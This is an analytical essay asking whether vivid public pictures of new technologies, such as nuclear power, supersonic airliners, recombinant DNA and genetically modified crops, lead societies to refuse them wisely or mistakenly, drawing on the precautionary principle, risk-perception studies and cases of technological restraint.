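# Does vivid public foresight of a technology lead to wise or mistaken refusal?

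## The question and the four technologies it is asked about

Societies sometimes refuse a new technology by banning it, no longer paying for it, or not buying it. They often do this early, when most people know the technology only from newspapers, films and the promises of those who want to sell it. People have long argued over whether such refusals make sense, and today they usually cite one of two stories from the twentieth century.

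In one story about nuclear power, engineers learned to make large amounts of electricity without smoke, but the public associated reactors with bombs and invisible poison, and many countries stopped building them and kept burning coal. The American investor Marc Andreessen tells a version of this story in a passage that appears in Techdirt's *New Year’s Message* (2023). He blames the precautionary principle (roughly, the rule that a society should guard against serious harm before the evidence is complete) and calls the outcome "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, gives a calmer version in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), which includes early deaths from air pollution among the losses that some countries accept to go without reactors.

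The other story is about the supersonic airliner, a passenger jet that flies faster than sound. People who expected window-rattling bangs over their houses campaigned against the plane, and the United States dropped its plan to build one. Britain and France built one that only their national airlines bought. In this story, ordinary people saw sooner than the planners that the plane would be loud and a waste of money.

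People tend to call a refusal wise or mistaken depending on which suits the technology they are arguing about, and neither story is as settled as it sounds. Opponents of nuclear power still point to accidents and to waste that stays dangerous for a very long time. In June 2026 the American government proposed lifting its old ban on supersonic flight over land.

In both stories, the public had a strong picture of a technology before it had lived with it for long. The question is whether such a picture makes a public's refusal more likely to be right, more likely to be wrong, or neither. "Vivid public foresight" here means a picture that is concrete, emotionally strong and widely shared before the technology is in wide use. It can be hopeful or fearful. A refusal is right, or wise, if its expected benefits exceeded its expected drawbacks on the evidence people had when they made it.

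The two stories don't compare refusals that followed a vivid picture with refusals in general, so they can't show whether vividness makes a wise refusal more likely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all refusals of new technologies are wise. If three quarters of the refusals that followed a vivid picture were wise, vividness would be a good sign, and a government that saw it in its own public would have reason to listen more closely. If only a quarter were wise, it would be a warning sign. If half were wise, vividness would not help distinguish wise refusals from mistaken ones, however much it moved people. No single case can show which of these is true, so one anecdote about reactors or airliners proves little.

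Vivid foresight could lead to wise or mistaken refusal. People who will have to live beside a technology may think about effects that its designers had no reason to dwell on, such as noise over other people's houses. But the harms that are easiest to picture aren't necessarily the largest. AI Impacts gives the example of electricity, where coal pollution kills continually but nuclear accidents are dramatic and dominate the news, and many people think nuclear power is more dangerous. *Demonized inventions* (Onusseit, 2023), a history of technology scares, describes how nineteenth-century Germans worried about a "railway sickness" that they attributed to vibration and speeds of about 30 kilometers an hour.

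The case for "neither" is less obvious, and rests on the possibility that a refusal has little to do with the picture that accompanies it. Calestous Juma, who studied 600 years of such controversies, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?* that resistance grows when the public thinks the benefits will go to a small group and the risks to everybody. That fits the supersonic airliner well, with its few passengers and the many people under its flight path. If Juma is right, the frightening picture may just be a way of complaining about unfairness, and the complaint could be justified even if the picture is very inaccurate. Some refusals hardly involve the public at all. Juma says Ottoman rulers opposed printing the Koran for nearly 400 years because it would have weakened the religious leaders.

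This question has become pressing because of artificial intelligence. Sixty-four percent of American adults think AI is developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), and even leaders of the companies building the most advanced systems want a slowdown (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Some refusals have already begun. In November 2026, voters in 46 of 47 local referendums chose to make data centers harder to build, according to The Telegraph's count in nuclear-news' *America’s AI backlash will change the world* (2026).

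### The four technologies

**The supersonic airliner.** An aircraft that flies faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a bang called a sonic boom. An American test pilot first flew faster than sound in 1947. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build a supersonic passenger plane, Concorde, and the United States began funding a larger rival soon afterward. American citizens' groups campaigned against the boom, some scientists worried about the upper atmosphere, and Congress ended the funding in 1971. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land. Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, traces that ban to surveys in which the public objected to the noise. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, mostly across the Atlantic. The FAA now wants to replace the ban with a noise limit,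 and the White House has ordered it to finish the standards by mid-2027, according to Daleo (2026), in *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*.

**Recombinant DNA** is DNA that scientists have cut from one organism and joined to the DNA of another, so that a bacterium, for example, makes a human protein. American biochemists worked out the method in the early 1970s. Scientists were the first to refuse it. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to observe a moratorium, or temporary halt, on certain experiments, for fear that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and replaced the moratorium with safety rules. The wider public joined in later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT,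 halted some of the work for several months, then allowed it under conditions. The American authorities afterward loosened their rules, and companies used the method to make insulin and other medicines.

**Nuclear power.** A nuclear power station splits heavy atoms, usually uranium, and uses the heat to make steam that drives a turbine. Physicists first ran a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in 1942, and the first stations supplied electricity in the 1950s. West Germans in the 1960s looked forward to a cheap and clean alternative to coal and oil, according to Onusseit. Opposition began locally, at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s and at Wyhl in southwestern Germany, where protesters occupied a building site in 1975. It spread after the accidents at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011). France built reactors on a large scale, while Italians voted against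 them in 1987 and Germany closed its last ones in 2023. The United States kept its existing plants but started almost no new ones after the late 1970s. AI Impacts attributes this to safety rules that grew stricter, sometimes during construction, and made building far more expensive.

**Genetically modified crops.** Scientists add genes to these plants by recombinant DNA methods, most often so that the plants survive a weedkiller or make their own insecticide. Researchers produced the first ones in the early 1980s, and American farmers adopted them quickly from the mid-1990s. Many Europeans rejected them. Supermarkets removed the ingredients from their own brands, and the European Union's governments approved no new varieties between the late 1990s and 2004. American officials saw this as a trade barrier, and leaked diplomatic cables show that they urged retaliation, according to the environmental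 news site Dialogue Earth. Farmers now grow these crops on a huge scale across North and South America, but grow very few in Europe. Europeans also use insulin made with the same basic technique, and few object to it.

### The precautionary principle

Much of the argument over these cases involves the precautionary principle, which people often shorten to "better safe than sorry". Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted at a United Nations conference. They agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This is a fairly modest commitment. It rules out one reason for delay but leaves open how likely the threat must be and how much a country should spend on it.

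Other versions go further. In 1998 some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference and agreed that precautions should follow whenever an activity raises threats of harm, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. They also wanted the proponent of the activity, rather than the public, to carry the burden of proof. For a new pesticide, the Rio wording bars a regulator from dismissing a plausible worry just because the studies are unfinished, while the Wingspread wording requires the manufacturer to show that the product is safe. The usual demand is for proof up to some threshold, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Critics often take it to mean safe beyond all doubt, which no product could satisfy, but *Precautionary Principles* treats that as a misunderstanding. A practical argument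 for moving the burden is that a company that may sell a product until somebody proves harm has a reason not to look for harm.

Andreessen's claim that the inventors of the precautionary principle meant it to stop civilian nuclear power fits poorly with the dates. The European Environment Agency dates explicit recognition of a need for the principle to the 1970s and 1980s, and the Rio Declaration followed in 1992, well after American utilities had all but stopped starting new reactors. He may mean the attitude rather than the legal rule, and caution about radiation certainly shaped the regulation of reactors. But an attitude is harder to date and to blame than a legal rule.

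A more serious objection is that the principle can recommend opposite things at once. Philosophers who try to make it precise often start from maximin, a rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one policy yields a benefit of 7 or 6 depending on how the world turns out, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because 6 is more than 5, even if the 15 is almost certain. That looks foolish, so the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the rule to situations where nobody can put reliable odds on the outcomes, the people deciding care little for gains above the safe minimum, the rejected options could end in something unacceptable, and the threats are realistic. Most of the dispute is then about whether a given technology meets those conditions.

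Even a restricted rule can contradict itself. If a country closes its reactors for fear of an accident and burns more coal instead, the coal also threatens serious harm, so someone could invoke the same principle against the closure. Daniel Steel, another philosopher, answers that a version of the principle must not recommend a precaution that it would also recommend against. In practice, anyone who wants to refuse a technology must then say what will replace it. Steel's requirement seems hard to dispute, though it makes "better safe than sorry" much less comforting.

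### False alarms and missed warnings

A society can respond wrongly to warnings in two ways. It can act on a false alarm, which is a warning of a harm that turns out not to exist or to be negligible, or it can ignore a correct warning until it is too late, which is a missed warning. Antivirus software has a similar problem. A stricter setting lets fewer dangerous files through but generally blocks more harmless ones, and a looser setting does the reverse.

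Statisticians call these mistakes false positives and false negatives, and scientists habitually guard mainly against false positives. They assume that two things are unconnected until strong data show otherwise, because a false claim in the textbooks misleads everyone who comes later. Some philosophers think regulators should lean the other way, since people can die if a dangerous substance is wrongly believed safe. Others reply that officials who keep discounting reassuring evidence will end up with a distorted view of the world and may do more harm than good. A partial answer is to separate the jobs, with scientists continuing to ask what is true while regulators decide what to do in the meantime.

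Asbestos is the standard example of a missed warning. Regulators disregarded the suspicion that it damaged the lungs because the causal link was unproven, and the proof came too late for many people. The European Environment Agency found such delays in many of its case studies, often lasting years or decades and sometimes more than a century. The 1976 swine flu scare in the United States was a false alarm. The government vaccinated people against an epidemic that never arrived, and the response led to some deaths.

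Even in hindsight, wise refusals are harder to tell from mistaken ones than these examples suggest. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, count a case as a regulatory false positive only if the authorities acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gives high confidence that the risk wasn't there. The scare about autism and the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine was plainly a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't meet this definition because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner put mobile phones and brain cancer under "the jury is still out" because they had too few long-term studies to settle the question.

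A false alarm also differs from a mistaken refusal. A government that gives up little by pausing a technology on a credible warning may have acted wisely even if the danger later proves imaginary. It can also be wrong to refuse a technology that is truly dangerous, if what people use instead is worse.

The evidence is also lopsided. Doctors eventually find the victims of a missed warning, but to establish a false alarm, researchers have to show that a harm is absent, and they rarely do so to everyone's satisfaction. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A ban makes a false alarm even harder to establish, because a power station that was never built has no safety record. Many old alarms therefore remain in dispute, and the number counted as false depends on who classifies them. In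 *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that an earlier version of Hansen's work labeled many highly uncertain risks "real" on questionable criteria.

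## What vivid public foresight is and how accurate it is

Vivid public foresight has to be specific, though it doesn't have to be true. "Nuclear power may have drawbacks" is too vague to count. A prediction that a reactor will blow up and leave the next county uninhabitable counts, and so does a prediction that a reactor will make electricity almost free.

Vivid public foresight differs from an expert warning, which comes from a few specialists who know something about how the harm would happen. Paul Berg's 1974 letter about recombinant DNA was an expert warning, since most people outside biology had never heard of gene splicing. A warning can become public foresight once journalists and novelists take it up, but many never do. For decades, doctors suspected that asbestos was harmful while the public had little picture of the danger.

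Numerical forecasts can be less vivid, because few people can picture very small probabilities. In 1974 Herbert Kouts, who ran reactor safety at the United States Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that a given reactor would have a major catastrophe once every one billion to ten billion years, according to *Who Killed Nuclear Energy and How to Revive It* (Penney, 2022).

A reaction to harm that people have already suffered also doesn't count as foresight. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific dropped radioactive dust on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of them died, and millions of Japanese stopped eating fish in response. The boundary is not always clear, though, because people use harm from one technology to imagine harm from another. When people later associated fallout from bombs with power stations, that was foresight about reactors.

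### Where the pictures came from

The fullest history of any such picture is *Images of nuclear energy*, by the historian of science Spencer Weart. It begins with Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy, who discovered in 1901 that radioactive atoms change from one element into another. Soddy blurted out that this was transmutation, the alchemists' dream of turning one metal into another. Rutherford begged him not to use the word, because people would take them for alchemists. Within a year Soddy was describing the earth as a storehouse of explosives that one man could set off. He also wrote that people who could transmute matter might thaw the poles and make the whole world a Garden of Eden.

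H. G. Wells read Soddy and turned both ideas into a 1913 novel, in which the phrase "atomic bomb" first appears. The bombs make cities uninhabitable for generations, and then world government, atom-powered cars and free love follow. Physicists didn't discover how to split the uranium atom until 1938, so the public had pictures of both atomic war and an atomic utopia 25 years before anyone knew how to bring about either.

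Most people in those years thought of radioactivity as medicine. Radium did help against some cancers, and by 1930 drug sellers offered about 100 patent remedies with radium as the active ingredient, for ailments ranging from warts to baldness. Newspapers also reported, correctly, that the rays could cause sterility, mutations and cancer. In *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, a Scientific American review of Weart's later book, David Ropeik describes the public mood before 1940 as decidedly positive. His evidence suggests only that the public wasn't especially afraid, since Weart found that three quarters of the headlines on American magazine articles about radiation were neutral or evenly divided between good and bad news.

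The fear appeared mostly in cheap fiction. In the 1936 film *The Invisible Ray*, Boris Karloff plays a scientist who builds a radium ray to cure the sick, starts to glow in the dark and kills people with his touch. Weart's *Death Rays*, which presented this history to a National Academy of Sciences panel on reactors, quotes a line from *The Doomsday Men* (1938): "I will peel the skin off the Earth like an orange".

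After Hiroshima, people drew on familiar images to make sense of the atomic bomb. Radio broadcasters talked of doomsday and Frankenstein before they had accurate reports. Many atomic scientists encouraged fear of the bomb because they hoped it would prevent another war, and a group at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory sent 42 mayors pieces of sand melted by the first test explosion.

The hopeful picture also revived, and this time governments and companies paid for it. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program promoted civilian nuclear technology around the world, partly to loosen its association with bombs. Disney broadcast *Our Friend the Atom* in 1957. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", and General Electric's "Atomsville, USA" exhibit was still teaching children about the wonders of fission at the 1964 World's Fair.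 In a 1956 national survey, three quarters of Americans supported nuclear power, a year before the country's first nuclear power plant was finished at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. American foresight about reactors was therefore mostly hopeful when almost nobody had any experience to go on.

Weart dates the turn to the argument over fallout in the mid-1950s, when radiation began to seem wholly evil, and he thinks this feeling had spread to civilian reactors by around 1970. His main inference is that the emotions can't have come from a realistic appraisal of the machines, since the emotions came first. The philosopher Robert Crease reports in *Nuclear fear revisited* that the nuclear disaster stories Weart discusses closely resemble disaster stories from before there was any nuclear technology, or much technology at all.

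Weart's account is persuasive about where the pictures came from, but less so about whether they were wrong, since an old picture can turn out to fit a new thing. Michael Gordin (2012), in *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, objects that the connection between bombs and reactors is partly material. Reactors make the plutonium for warheads, and the same American agencies promoted reactors and manufactured weapons, so people who linked the two weren't only confusing symbols. Gordin also notes that Weart openly supports nuclear energy, which may affect how much of the fear he attributes to imagery. Some of the fear was also ordinary and didn't depend on such imagery. According to Onusseit, the protesters who occupied the building site at Wyhl in 1975 worried about groundwater.

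Early predictions of nuclear technology were more accurate about the kinds of effects it would have than about their size. Wells was right that there would be atomic bombs and that they would spread radioactivity, but he overestimated the lasting damage, since people live in Hiroshima today. The newspapers were right that radiation causes cancer, though Ropeik writes that the bomb survivors' lifetime cancer death rate rose by less than one percent. The hopeful predictions were at least as far off. Reactors make large amounts of electricity, but it isn't free, and nobody has used nuclear power to thaw the poles.

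Fiction had also given the public frightening images of science before gene splicing was invented. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, and Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain*, in which a microbe from space kills almost everyone in an Arizona town, appeared in 1969, a few years before biochemists learned to join DNA from different organisms. The psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein noted in 1981 that the scarier scenarios about recombinant DNA had received wider publicity, and that people imagined the laboratories as full of raging beasts. A decade later the Boston Globe (1991) compared the old fear to a 1950s horror film in which a lone experiment produces a "super pest", and reported that few scientists still believed in it. The remaining worry was about what would happen if the new crops worked as planned. A weakness of vivid foresight is that accidents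 are much easier to picture than the side effects of success.

We can date the vivid public picture of modified crops almost to the day. On 16 June 1992 the New York Times printed a letter from Paul Lewis of Newton Center, Massachusetts, about the American decision not to review engineered crops one by one. If scientists wanted to sell us "Frankenfood", he wrote, perhaps it was time to "gather the villagers, light some torches and head to the castle". Grant Barrett's *new term?* (1999) reproduces the letter, and Fred Shapiro's *Frankenfood* (1999) confirms through a news database search that Lewis coined the word. The first engineered vegetable on American shelves, the slow-softening Flavr Savr tomato, went on sale in 1994 (Smith, 2004, *Genetically Modified Foods*). Its maker withdrew it two years later because of low yields and a lack of consumer interest.

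The hopeful version came first here too. The Genetic Literacy Project, a website that defends biotechnology, quotes the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin on how American newspapers first welcomed a tomato that wouldn't rot on the way to market, and only later wrote about a "killer tomato". In Britain, the Co-op supermarkets had said by the end of 1994 that they wouldn't stock engineered tomato products, before the government had licensed any.

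People used "Frankenstein" to describe several other foods before they used it for engineered tomatoes. Word Histories' *‘Frankenstein food’* (2022) quotes a 1969 letter to a New York newspaper about "Frankenstein food technologists" who bleached flour, and a 1971 Weight Watchers column in which "Frankenstein foods" are the ones you can't resist, such as French fries. In 1973 the president of a British naturopaths' association warned that artificial meat might cause new cancers that would make Frankenstein "pale into insignificance". Twenty years later other people said much the same about engineered tomatoes. Because the same image was used for bleached flour, artificial meat and engineered tomatoes, it can't help anyone work out which of them is dangerous.

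People who feared sonic booms from supersonic airliners were imagining more of a noise that military jets already made. If vivid foresight is ever reliable, it should be in cases like this, where people have experienced the harm before and can picture roughly how large it would be. For other technologies, such as AI, many people get their first picture from fiction.

### How researchers measure the pictures

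Historians can show that a picture of a technology existed, but not how many people held it or how strongly. In the 1970s, psychologists in Eugene, Oregon, began to measure this. In their best-known study, published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power.

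Besides judging risks and benefits, the participants rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales. Five scales covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how precisely the people at risk know the danger, how precisely scientists know it, and how far skill or care can protect people. The other four covered whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread "on the level of a gut reaction", and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

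When people rated a hazard as catastrophic, they usually also rated it as fatal and dreadful. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups scales whose ratings rise and fall together, to reduce the nine scales to two factors. **Dread risk** combined catastrophe, certain death and dread. **Unknown risk** combined newness, delayed harm, lack of consent and poor understanding. In later studies, dread risk also included lack of control and an unfair split of risks and benefits. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of nearly every scale, while X-rays, which also involve radiation, did not.

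Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 people whom they recruited online in August 2013. They copied the 30 items and kept as close as they could to the old wording. After almost 40 years the order in which people ranked the risks was practically unchanged and the same two factors explained it, though dread mattered more than before. The participants put nuclear power second of the 30 for risk, behind handguns and ahead of smoking and motor vehicles, even though the instructions asked them to consider the risk of dying. They didn't think it was useless either, and put it ninth for benefit. (They earned $3 for a task that took about 90 minutes, so some of the finer numbers may reflect fatigue. The stability of the ranking is hard to explain that way.)

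The two factors come from average ratings, so they describe how hazards differ from each other and don't show that dread causes any particular person's opposition. Most of the 30 items were familiar, so these are mainly studies of general attitudes. They bear on foresight only for items that few participants had dealt with directly, such as nuclear power. A dread rating of 7 records how strong a feeling is but not what the person imagines.

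Researchers use word association to find out what the public imagines. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman describe four telephone surveys about an underground nuclear waste store that the American government wanted to build at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Interviewers asked 3,334 people, in Nevada, Southern California, Phoenix and the country as a whole, for the first thoughts or images that came to mind. Their answers were foresight in the strict sense because the store didn't exist.

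The answers contained exactly 10,000 images, which the researchers sorted into 13 categories. Two of these categories, negative consequences and negative concepts, accounted for more than 56 percent of the images. The most common single answers were "dangerous" (539 times), "danger" (378), "death" (306) and "pollution" (276). Positive images made up 1 percent, and "safe" came up 37 times. Another 232 images were about war, weapons and annihilation. Almost nobody mentioned electricity, although the waste comes from generating it.

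In Nevada the researchers also asked people to rate their own images from very negative to very positive. More than 90 percent of those whose first image was very negative said they would vote against the store, and more than half of those whose first image was positive said they would vote for it. A single survey can't show whether the image or the opinion came first, since people who already oppose a project will naturally think of something nasty when asked about it. Men and women, rich and poor, and left and right gave much the same images in these samples, which fits better with people absorbing the images from a shared culture than with each person working them out from the facts.

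### How accurate ordinary judgment is

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, from the same Oregon group, tested how well people know which causes of death are more common. They made 106 pairs from 41 causes and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans, and by how many times. The participants were 111 people who answered an advertisement in a student newspaper and 77 members of the League of Women Voters.

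The students chose correctly about 71 percent of the time and the League members 77 percent, which is better than guessing. Both groups usually picked the more common cause when it was at least twice as common as the other. But they made some large mistakes. Stroke killed 85 percent more people than all accidents together, yet only 20 percent of the students picked stroke, and on average the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as stroke. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed 20 times as many.

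In a further experiment, 74 people estimated numbers of deaths directly. The researchers told one group, as a reference point, that motor vehicles killed 50,000 Americans a year. These are some of that group's average estimates.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
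| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. This may partly reflect how people handle numbers, because the other group, whose reference point was 1,000 deaths from electrocution, gave lower estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. People also misjudged particular causes. Diabetes killed about twice as many people as homicide, but the estimate for homicide was four times the estimate for diabetes.

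Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people were judging by how easily examples came to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had proposed in 1973 that people often judge how common something is in this way, and called the habit the availability heuristic. It works well unless something other than frequency makes things memorable. In the period the researchers checked, the local newspaper in Eugene reported 278 deaths from homicide, 29 from suicide and none from diabetes, though suicide was more common than homicide. If people learn about death from newspapers, on this account, they will overestimate how often people die from sensational causes.

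This became a standard finding in psychology, but the evidence for it now looks weaker than its fame suggests. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reviewed 816 articles from a literature search and found only two other studies that measured both news coverage and people's estimates for the same causes of death, one with 45 people in Germany and one with 85 in Switzerland. In all three datasets the media overreported dramatic deaths. People also overestimated dramatic causes and underestimated quiet ones in the original data, but not in the German and Swiss data. With the three datasets combined, Pachur found moderate evidence that people's estimates showed no such difference between dramatic and quiet causes. The number of cases people could recall among their own friends, relatives and acquaintances consistently predicted their estimates.

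Pachur's combined sample is small, and his method compares only the order in which people rank the causes, which could hide errors in how large their estimates are. He also limits his claim to judgments of how often the causes occur. News coverage may still change how worried people are, as the sociologist Allan Mazur found. But the result counts against the idea that the public simply repeats what it sees on television.

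The safeguard that Pachur found helps less with vivid foresight of a new technology. If people correct for lopsided news coverage by thinking of people they know, they need to know someone who was affected. Most people have relatives who have died of heart disease, but in 1956 almost nobody knew anyone who had died in a reactor accident, and anyone a reactor had saved from coal smoke wouldn't have known it. When hardly anyone uses a technology yet, nearly all the examples come from films, newspapers and promoters, and people have few cases of their own to check them against.

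Lay people also differ from experts in how they judge risk. In Slovic's 1987 comparison in *Science*, League members and college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts in risk assessment ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays as riskier than the lay groups did. Overall, the experts' rankings followed the yearly death figures much more closely than the public's did.

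Expert estimates can also be wrong, especially about a new technology, so they are an imperfect standard for judging the public's. Kouts told the Associated Press in 1974 that there would probably never be a major accident in a nuclear power plant. At the odds he gave, 500 reactors would have a catastrophe at most about once in two million years. Chernobyl exploded 12 years later. It was a Soviet design, but the reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 were American designs. Death statistics are excellent evidence about the risk of bicycles, but in 1974 there were hardly any for reactor accidents. Experts had to rely on models of what might go wrong, which can leave out accidents the modelers didn't imagine.

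### Misjudged odds or different values

One explanation for the gap between experts and the public is that the public gets the odds wrong. Ropeik takes roughly this view of nuclear power, and blames the fear of it for an energy policy that relied on coal and killed hundreds of thousands of people through air pollution. Slovic has long argued instead that the public means more by "risk" than a number of deaths. On this view, people also care whether the deaths come all at once, whether the victims agreed to the danger, and whether the people who bear the risk are the ones who benefit. Experts who count only deaths leave these things out, so the two groups would disagree even if they agreed about every probability.

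The best evidence for Slovic's view comes from lay people's estimates of deaths in the late 1970s. When the Oregon group asked how many Americans each of the 30 items killed in an average year, League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest number. They still ranked it the riskiest, so the reason can't have been that they thought it was killing a lot of people. They were thinking about a very bad year. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor accident kills 50,000 people once in a thousand years. That averages 50 deaths a year, about half as many as lightning caused in the American figures above. A society might still reasonably fear the reactor more than lightning, because losing a city does damage that scattered deaths don't.

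Respondents to the waste surveys also objected on grounds of fairness. When asked whether a state that produces no high-level nuclear waste should have to take other states' waste, 76 percent of the national sample said no. Most people in the national and Californian samples considered a single national store the least fair of five options. This complaint is close to Juma's point that people resist when a few get the benefits and everyone gets the risks, and better estimates of leakage wouldn't address it. About 68 percent also disagreed that the Department of Energy could be trusted to disclose accidents promptly. They had reason to, since the department's weapons plants had leaked so badly that officials expected the cleanup to cost more than $150 billion.

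But Slovic's explanation can't cover everything. Slovic and colleagues report that when researchers asked people to describe a typical reactor accident, even before Three Mile Island, the descriptions resembled the aftermath of a nuclear war. A power reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb, so this was a factual mistake, which people's values can't explain. The 2013 participants were also supposed to be judging the risk of dying when they put nuclear power above smoking. Perhaps they ignored the instruction and judged how bad each seemed overall, but it's at least as likely that many of them misjudged that risk.

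The qualities in the dread factor also don't all deserve the same weight. Critics can point to a lack of consent or an unfair distribution, and governments can change them, for example by paying people who live near a waste site. The feeling of dread is harder to count as a reason in itself. It's unpleasant, which matters a little, but a death from coal smoke is still a death if the person never dreaded the smoke, and that person didn't agree to it either. If dread makes people choose coal, then on a plain reading it has made them worse off.

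Giving people accurate information doesn't always reduce their fear. In 1989 Taiwan's atomic energy authorities ran an expensive campaign to build support for a new reactor, and Weart reports that surveys showed it made people more worried, if it had any effect. This fits the first explanation, because even a reassuring leaflet about accidents brings accidents to mind. It also fits the second, because a leaflet about probabilities doesn't address the objection that people weren't asked. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposes a broader framework, in which a hazard interacts with psychology, institutions and culture so that public concern can grow far beyond what experts think the hazard deserves. The framework is a sensible description, but it doesn't establish how much of the extra concern is mistaken.

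Both explanations can be true of the same person. A Nevadan might have voted against Yucca Mountain for a good reason, not wanting to take other states' waste, and also for a bad one, picturing a mushroom cloud over the site.

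## What collective refusal is and what makes it wise or mistaken

That Nevadan would have been taking part in a collective refusal, which is any decision or pattern of conduct by which a society bans, suspends, defunds, blocks or declines to buy a technology. These forms differ in who decides, what they cost and how easy they are to undo, so similar fears can have quite different results in different places.

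### The forms of refusal

The plainest form of collective refusal is a ban, which a government usually imposes with no end date, like the American rule against civil supersonic flight over land. A moratorium is meant to end once some evidence or a set of rules arrives, as the biologists' halt of 1974 did within a year. Governments can also stop funding a technology, as Congress did with the American supersonic airliner. That takes one budget vote, but it only works when the state is the main source of money.

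Opponents who can't win over the national government may still block a technology at a particular site. The social psychologist Bauer (1995), in *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power*, gives the example of Zwentendorf, a reactor near Vienna. Austrians held a referendum on it in 1978, and the owners mothballed it before it had produced any electricity. Blocking a site can also just move the technology elsewhere. When Bauer wrote, people widely expected biotechnology companies that met local resistance or strict safety rules to build their laboratories in other countries.

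Rules can stop a technology without banning it, by making it so expensive that nobody wants to build it. This kind of refusal is hard to see while it's happening because no official announces it. According to a German history that Bauer cites, a unit of nuclear electricity in 1980 cost 5.71 times what it had cost in 1968. Some of that increase was probably general inflation, but Bauer attributes the industry's worsening economics at least partly to pressure from the anti-nuclear movement.

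Finally, people can decline to buy. Bauer separates a boycott, which is deliberate, from ordinary not-buying, which may come from ignorance, lack of opportunity or habit. Someone who had never heard of the slow-softening tomato wasn't really refusing it. But the effect on the company is the same, and Bauer chose to study effects whether or not anyone intended them. Intention matters more for judging foresight, since only someone with some picture of the technology can have acted on that picture.

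The form a refusal takes depends partly on the technology. Bauer points out that a country faces something close to a yes-or-no choice about nuclear power, while people can each decide how much to use computers. Spreading resistance across many small choices may keep it from becoming a movement.

### How often societies refuse

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected cases that count against the belief that societies never really turn down a useful technology and that refusing is therefore pointless. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them and defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have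 spread "death dust". The Soviet Union also cancelled an early version of the internet. In the early 1990s, the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year program to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

Maas lists about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis. The number is probably too high as a count of refusals, because he also includes delays in which nobody refused anything. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas also suggests that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but the weak batteries of the time explain this at least as well.

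Officials, generals and investors made most of these decisions, often while the public knew little about them. Maas thinks concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure was the real reason in only a few cases. His list is good evidence that societies can refuse a technology, but much weaker evidence about whether publics refuse, or do it well.

Maas thinks the number is too low, because people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and mostly forget the machines that nobody built. When a government does give something up, people tend to assume afterward that it would never have worked. He may well be right, but nobody can count the hidden cases, so the list can't be turned into a rate. Maas doesn't expect AI to be easy to restrain. Past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build, earned no money during development and belonged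 to a single institution, or when the public disliked it, and he finds these conditions weaker or missing for AI.

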